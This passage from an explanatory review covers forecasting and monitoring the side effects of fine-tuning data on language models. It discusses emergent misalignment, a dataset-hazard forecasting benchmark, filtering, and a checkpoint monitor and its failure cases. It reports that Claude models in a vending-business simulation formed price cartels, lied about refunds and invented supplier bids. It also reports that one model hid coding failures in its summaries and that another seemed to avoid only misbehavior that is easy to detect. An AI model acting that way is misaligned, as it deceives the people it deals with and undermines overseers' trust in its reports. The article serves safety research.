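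Using a more powerful model does not reliably help. Sol, the most expensive of the three versions of GPT-5.6, was best at identifying data made with one of the subliminal-learning techniques. Terra did better than Sol on the data from the breeding search, and Luna, the cheapest, did best on the data from reinforcement learning.

### Showing a model the examples instead of training on them

To predict a side effect, a reader has to put it into words. A developer could avoid this by putting some training examples and a test question in the model's prompt, as a substitute for fine-tuning, and seeing how the model answers. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, this worked well for a base model but poorly for its instruction-tuned version. The method also fails for emergent misalignment, which appears after fine-tuning on insecure code but not when the insecure code is only in the prompt.

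Tianyi Qiu led a project in the Anthropic Fellows program that tried to close this gap by training a model to answer as if it had been fine-tuned on the examples it sees. Suppose the examples contain bad career advice and the test question is about how much to invest. The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model on the career advice and ask it the question. It might say to put everything into the stock market. They then give the original model the question with a few pieces of career advice in its prompt, and train it to produce the copy's answer. In symbols, training lowers

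$$L(\phi) = -\log p_\phi(a \mid e_1, \dots, e_k, q),$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are examples from one subject, $q$ is a question from another, $a$ is the fine-tuned copy's answer, and $\phi$ stands for the weights of the forecasting model. After enough pairs of subjects, the hope is that the model can do the same for a dataset on which nobody has fine-tuned a copy.

Qiu's team used 100 subjects, such as careers, education and finance, each with its own set of bad advice for fine-tuning. They trained the forecasting model on all 2,500 pairs that combine fine-tuning data from one of 50 subjects with questions from one of the same 50. They tested it on pairs in which the fine-tuning data, the questions or both came from the other 50 subjects. An LLM judge rated the predicted and real answers for evil from 0 to 100, and the model's error was the typical size of the difference between the two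 ratings.

A low error could still mean very little, because some questions bring out evil answers whatever the training data was, and some datasets make a model evil on every subject. The researchers therefore included two baselines that each ignore one side of the pair. Here is an invented example with ratings for evil:

| Fine-tuned on bad advice about | Questions about finance | Questions about cooking |
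|---|---|---|
| Careers | 60 | 20 |
| Medicine | 40 | 0 |

A baseline that uses only the subject of the questions would predict the column averages, 50 for finance and 10 for cooking, and be off by 10 points every time. A baseline that uses only the training data would predict the row averages, 40 for careers and 20 for medicine, and be off by 20. Both are hard to beat because they use results from real fine-tuning runs. A forecasting model that can't beat the question-only baseline hasn't shown that it can tell one dataset from another.

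The method failed with Qwen2.5-0.5B, where both baselines had lower errors than the forecasts. By correlation, which ignores errors in the overall level, the forecasts beat the baseline that uses only the training data but not the one that uses only the questions. The question-only baseline was nearly perfect, which means that the choice of training dataset made very little difference for the forecasts to predict.

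With Qwen3-4B, the method's forecasts were more accurate on all three kinds of new pairs than both baselines and an untrained model given examples in its prompt. Only real fine-tuning gave more accurate results. A developer could therefore get a useful forecast for a new dataset of this kind from a single prompt, although building the forecasting model first takes dozens of fine-tuning runs.

This success was on an easy problem. All 100 datasets contained bad advice, and a person who saw a few examples could probably guess that bad advice about gardening makes a model give bad advice about cars, though the project did not compare the model with people. For a harder test, the researchers used trivial beliefs and preferences, such as how many books a model claims to read. The method also did well on these with a 14-billion-parameter model, but the links were still fairly easy to guess. For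 instance, a model that learned to want an artistic job also said that it handled stress with creative activities.

The forecasting model showed slight skill in one case. The training data associated numbers with places and used old German names for cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig. After fine-tuning on it, a model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the aggressor. A model that was given the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them answered Ukraine and Russia, as it might have without them. The forecasting model predicted Belgium and Montenegro, which differed from the usual answer but was still wrong.

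Qiu's team could not test the method on effects that people fail to predict. They tried to reproduce known cases, including nine from Betley and colleagues' work on effects like the one from the old bird names, but none appeared in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues' collection would make such a test possible, because its side effects appear in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The test would need repeated training runs, since about a third of the effects Ye and colleagues retested did not reappear.

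### Whether a dataset will do harm

Ye and colleagues established that a dataset produces one of eight behaviors, then asked which one. But a developer usually needs to know first whether the dataset will cause any harm. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with more than 5,000 questions. Each question is about the probability that fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a specific failure, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common.

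Chen and colleagues used 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 subtly bad answers, such as overconfident financial forecasts or needlessly weak help with code. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 confirmed as bad but that a GPT-5 safety monitor would not flag. Six datasets consist of sound questions and answers. The other 16 draw on two public collections of training data, Dolci and UltraChat, either clean or with bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

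To measure a failure mode, they gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, and counted how often it chose the one bad answer. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift, which they estimated from fine-tuning on the six sound datasets. This rule prevents a forecaster from getting credit for predicting changes that any training would cause.

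For the final test, Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets, so each of the 426 questions concerned a new model and new data. The failure became more common in 22% of cases. They scored the forecasts mainly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

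| Forecaster | Reads the dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model that is about to be fine-tuned | Yes | 0.448 |
| 17 leading language models, simply asked | Yes | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | Yes | 0.682 |
| How often the failure mode increased in earlier runs | No | 0.713 |
| The same, plus how often the model fails before training | No | 0.736 |
| Three leading models, shown results from weaker models | Yes | 0.72 to 0.76 |
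| Ratings of the data combined with both rates | Yes | 0.801 |

Leading models predicted the effects poorly when simply asked. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653. On a version of the test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, no better than chance. Models did even worse at predicting their own changes, perhaps only because those models are weaker than the others. Still, this is consistent with the poor results Hunter and colleagues got when they asked models, including Claude Opus 5.5, to forecast changes in traits.

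This result is compatible with GPT-5.6 Sol's success in Ye and colleagues' study because the tasks differ. A model can pick which of eight behaviors best fits a dataset by comparing their descriptions with the text. To predict whether training will clearly increase deception, a forecaster also needs to know how easily deception increases in general, which the training examples don't show. A simple count from earlier runs provides that information, and it predicted better than all 17 models without using the dataset.

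Chen and colleagues' own method separates these two jobs. GPT-5 first explores the dataset with search tools, reading 100 to 200 of its examples, and writes a short report on any troubling patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and rates how consistently the data pushes a model toward each of the 16 failure modes. A formula fitted to earlier training runs turns the ratings into a probability $p$:

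$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,r + 2.40\,m - 0.50\,c - 0.19\,b.$$

Here $r$ is how often the failure mode increased in earlier runs, $c$ is the rating for that failure mode, $m$ is the highest of the 16 ratings, and $b$ is how often the model fails before training. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If $c$ and $m$ are each one standard deviation higher, the forecast rises to 48%. If the failure mode is also unusually common, it rises to 71%.

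The formula relies on the highest rating much more than on the rating for the failure mode in question. Data that pushes hard in any one bad direction tends to make several other failures more common too, as it does in emergent misalignment. (The negative weight on $c$ does not mean that a push toward deception makes deception less likely. The two ratings are almost the same number, with a correlation of 0.97, and leaving $c$ out changes nothing.)

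Reading the data raised the AUROC by only about 0.07 compared with the best forecast that ignores the data. But this understates how useful reading is to a developer choosing between datasets for one model. A forecast that ignores the data can't help with that choice, and neither can a forecast from drift, so only the ratings distinguish one dataset from another.

The ratings provide almost no information about how different models will react to the same data, because three of the four numbers in the formula are the same for every model and the fourth has a small weight. Adding the ratings did not improve the forecasts within a single dataset, where the AUROC was 0.84 with or without them. Chen and colleagues describe their method as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is.

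When its prompt included the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 at ranking cases, nearly as high as the formula, but its probabilities were poor. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Sol scored 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula and 0.174 for answering 25% every time. A developer who needs a probability, and not just a ranking, should use a fitted formula to calculate it from the numbers.

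The main test uses a narrow range of data. Of its nine datasets, six are versions of UltraChat, and four of the five with planted bad examples contain flattery. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 random choices of models and datasets to hold out, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The main result is therefore typical, but performance on any particular new dataset could be quite different. Each bad answer in these datasets also contains an identifiable fault, unlike in the datasets of Ye and colleagues, so nobody yet knows how the method would rate data such as a collection of cheerful recipes.

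Giving a model the results of weaker models on the same dataset also improved its predictions. Three leading models' scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model's results. One trial run on a small model may therefore improve a prediction more than switching to a better reader, at least when the reader has no record of earlier runs.

### Removing the examples a forecast points to

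Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean datasets. Their program forecasts which failures a dataset will cause and gives the forecast to a classifier, a language model that decides which examples to drop. In a labeled mixture, half of the examples were sound, a quarter were flattering business advice and a quarter were deliberately poor coding help. The classifier caught 2% of the poor coding answers without the forecast and 21% with it.

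The program removed 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. The table shows how much fine-tuning then raised the share of bad multiple-choice answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | All the data | 244 examples removed using forecasts | 244 random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
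| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, deleting examples at random worked better than deleting examples chosen using the forecasts, and the same was true for a second forecast-based selection. The improvements over using all the data were also tiny, except in Qwen3.5-4B, because UltraChat contains little that could cause harm. After Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of it with flattering business advice, filtering reduced the increase in bad answers by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

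The multiple-choice results may not carry over to real conversations. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning GPT-4.1's behavior was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the UltraChat data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

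## Business-skills training in Claude Opus 4.7 and what a warning is worth

Many of the datasets described so far were built for experiments, but Claude Opus 4.7 is a commercial model. Anthropic trained it in business skills and in resisting exploitation by other AI agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but much worse at running a simulated business.

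Anthropic discovered the effect only after training Opus 4.7. It couldn't assess the downsides of avoiding it until it had also trained and tested a model without the business-skills training.

### How the dishonesty came to light

Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, keeps the machine stocked and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

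According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic investigates how training environments affect its models' alignment, and it traced part of Opus 4.7's misbehavior to the business training, though its account gives no figure for how much.

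Andon Labs found no deception in Opus 4.8 and less price-fixing, though in one run the model agreed on prices with its competitors and charged about 34% more for its main drinks. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its reasoning seemed to be about possible punishment rather than ethics, so it might behave differently where it sees no risk of punishment. It also often noted that it was in a simulation.

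Opus 4.8 was also more honest outside business. When Anthropic asked models to summarize transcripts of coding work that had partly failed, Opus 4.8 left out important failures in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the new version is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. But the two versions differ in more than the business training, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from removing it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that most of the evaluator models were also Claude models, which may share the blind spots of the model they were judging.

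Because of this uncertainty, it is unclear whether the case is a side effect in the strict sense. Lying to a simulated supplier is within the domain of business training, but hiding a failed test in a coding project is not. Anthropic describes the dishonesty as unintended but doesn't distinguish between these two kinds.

### What removing the training cost

The average balances at the end of the year were:

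| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic attributes the lower balances to these two weaknesses, but the missing training may not explain the whole drop.

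Some of it probably comes from how the model manages its memory. When the record of the simulated year gets too long to process, the model continues from a shortened version. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as it did at High effort, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max, so it had to shorten its record more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost too much information as a result. The gap between the two versions was about $7,900 at Max but only $2,200 at High, which fits this explanation. Some of Opus 4.8's other failures also fit it, such as leaving the machine mostly empty and rewriting the same strategy document about 100 times in a run. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning, which business training would have helped little with.

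Chance could also affect the scores, because each is an average of only five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A $9,000 loss in one run would lower the average by $1,800.

Part of the missing income may also be money Opus 4.7 made by lying, which Anthropic would presumably be glad to give up. But a dishonest model doesn't necessarily earn more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. In another simulation it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level.

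When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached a record average of $11,182, but it still fabricated bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

The removed training had also covered robustness against adversarial agents, and Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to prompt injection in several tests. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models could reason before answering and had no extra safeguards.

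| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, up to 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Coding, one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Coding, up to 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Web browsing, up to 10 attempts | 78.3% | 62.8% |

The browsing test favors Opus 4.8 because the testers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review also titled *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks the weaker results are probably due to removing the training. Anthropic doesn't make this connection, and argues that in coding Opus 4.8 better balances resisting attacks with not mistaking harmless content for them. If Mowshowitz is right, removing the training made the model more honest but somewhat less secure, as well as less skilled at business.

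### What a forecast would have changed

Anthropic's reference to training environments suggests that it used reinforcement learning. If so, there was no fixed set of answers to read or project onto a trait direction. A forecaster could still have let the starting model negotiate with simulated suppliers and checked whether it got higher rewards when it lied. It probably would have if the reward depended on profit, because inventing a competitor's lower quote is an easy way to get a discount. Someone who knew how the environment worked might have guessed this without measuring anything.

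But Anthropic couldn't have decided what to do just from knowing that the model would become more dishonest. It also needed to know how much more dishonest the model would become, whether the model would lie about things other than business, and how much skill it would lose without the training. The methods described so far predict the size of an effect poorly, and a forecast of dishonesty doesn't show how useful the training is.

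A warning could still have helped. Anthropic could have tested Opus 4.7 at intervals during training for lying in negotiations and, for comparison, trained a second version without the business environments. It could also have started work on replacement training one model earlier.

### Responding to a warning

A developer who receives a warning can drop the data, which prevents any harm it would have done but also gives up its benefit. If the warning was wrong, the developer loses a good dataset without preventing any harm.

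Filtering out the worst examples may keep more of the benefit, though in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments filtering worked well for refusals and did little for narrower behaviors. With reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is to change the reward, for example by having an LLM judge penalize deals won by lying, but the model may then learn to lie in ways the judge doesn't notice. Andon Labs saw a possible sign of this in Fable 5, which lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to get it to. They speculate that the model avoids misbehavior that is easy to detect, which isn't necessarily the most harmful kind.

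A less drastic response is to train on the data as planned but add a test for the predicted behavior. The test is worth adding even if the warning is probably wrong, because a false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary test. It should include subjects outside the training domain, since a model might learn to lie only to suppliers or to everyone. It should also be realistic, because good behavior in an obvious test may not carry over to real use. In findings Anthropic quotes, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Opus 4.8 could tell real usage data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

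Finally, the developer can accept the side effect. This may be sensible when flattery increases slightly and skill improves a lot. But much of the harm falls on customers, so the developer should tell them about the side effect. A company that uses a model to negotiate with suppliers would want to know that the model sometimes invents competing offers.

### Counting the false alarms

As an invented example, suppose a developer has 200 datasets, and 10 of them would cause a serious side effect. A screen catches 7 of those 10 and wrongly flags 19 of the other 190.

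| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious side effect | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| No serious side effect | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The screen correctly classifies 70% of the harmful datasets and 90% of the harmless ones, but only 7 of its 26 warnings (27%) are correct. Serious side effects are rare here, so a 10% error rate on the 190 harmless datasets produces 19 false warnings, more than the number of correct ones. The screen also misses three harmful datasets.

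If the developer dropped all 26 flagged datasets, they would lose 19 good ones, so testing them makes more sense. Suppose a test consists of training a model on one dataset and measuring its behavior, and that it always finds a serious side effect if there is one. The developer then runs 26 tests to catch 7 effects, or about 3.7 tests for each. Testing the remaining 174 datasets would catch the other 3, at 58 tests each.

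If the screen costs almost nothing, it is worth having when an undetected side effect would do more damage than 3.7 tests cost. When the damage exceeds the cost of 58 tests, the developer should test every dataset, and the warnings only help decide which to test first. For a small company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about deliveries, the damage may fall between these limits. For a model with millions of users, a serious side effect probably does more damage than 58 short trial runs cost, though perhaps not more than 58 full training runs cost.

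Warnings can also help after training. If the developer trains one model on all 200 datasets together and finds that it lies, the result doesn't identify which dataset is responsible, but the 26 flagged ones are a good place to start looking.

### Training briefly and testing the result

The main alternative to screening is to train on the data briefly and test the resulting model. *TuneAhead* uses a short trial to predict performance on a task. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset for 100 steps, which took about eight minutes, and recorded ten measurements, such as how steadily the loss fell. A predictor fitted to earlier runs combined these with 14 properties of the dataset, such as the share of near-duplicates, to estimate the fully trained model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

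On 370 held-out runs, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 points of the real score. The error rose to 3.38 points with only the trial measurements and 3.50 with only the properties of the data, so reading the data and briefly training on it provided different information.

The trial takes about 5% of the compute of a full run, but the predictor has to learn from many completed runs. The researchers collected more than 1,300 for Qwen, which took roughly 3,900 GPU-hours at about three GPU-hours each. A different model needs its own set of runs. With 400 runs on Llama 3 8B, the typical error was 5.02 points.

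Even this predictor is less reliable when the outcome it predicts is rare. If success means scoring above 55%, 38.2% of the held-out runs succeed. *TuneAhead* would select 36.1% of the runs for full training, and nearly all of these would be successes. If the threshold is 70%, only 2.9% of runs succeed, but *TuneAhead* would select 8.8%. Its selection would include 84% of the successes, but only about 28% of the selected runs would be successes, which is close to the share of correct warnings in the invented example.

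The paper also warns against using the method as a safety filter, because the method doesn't assess factual accuracy or safety. A version built to predict business performance might have strongly recommended the training that made Opus 4.7 dishonest. To find side effects, a developer has to test the model's behavior after the trial.

Such tests measure what the model actually does, including how large the effect is and how much skill the training adds, which is a big advantage over screening. They may also be practical. If each trial takes 5% of the compute of a full run, trials on all 200 datasets take as much as ten full runs, while trials on only the 26 flagged ones take as much as 1.3. A developer who can spare the extra compute has little reason to accept the three side effects that screening misses. But a trial followed by tests reveals only the behaviors someone thought to test for.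 Reading the data beforehand can suggest what to look for, such as lying when the reward depends on the price of a deal.

A side effect can also appear after the trial has ended, as emergent misalignment did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. Monitoring the whole training run can catch such late changes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tested a monitor that checks the model every ten steps. It measures how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts has moved along seven trait directions, including one for honesty. A formula fitted to earlier runs uses these seven numbers to estimate what percentage of the model's answers would be misaligned, and the monitor raises an alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

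The researchers tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, using four models and three datasets that were not used in the fitting. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on a single "evil" direction missed 3.7% and raised false alarms on 25.5%, so the additional directions helped. With error rates of 1.8% and 2.0%, screening the 200 invented datasets would produce about 14 warnings, of which about 10 would be right. But the monitor only works on a model that is already in training, so the developer would have to start a run on every dataset.

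The monitor also gives little advance notice. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before measured misalignment crossed 6% in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The monitor therefore mainly saves the developer from running a full set of behavioral tests at every checkpoint. It can also show when to stop training, if someone is watching and has kept an earlier checkpoint.

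Most of the work goes into fitting the formula, which took 48 training runs and behavioral tests at 624 checkpoints. A developer can reuse the fitted formula for similar runs, but not for very different ones. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint, and it still missed 16.4% after being refitted on that model. The original monitor missed about 22% when training used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

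The monitor also has to be fitted on runs that went wrong. With three datasets of harmful advice left out of the fitting, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. With a dataset about extreme sports also left out, which had made all four models misaligned, it missed 68%. A developer using it on business training would therefore need earlier runs that had produced a similar kind of dishonesty. Even then, the monitor might miss a model that lies only while bargaining, because its neutral prompts might never bring out the lying.
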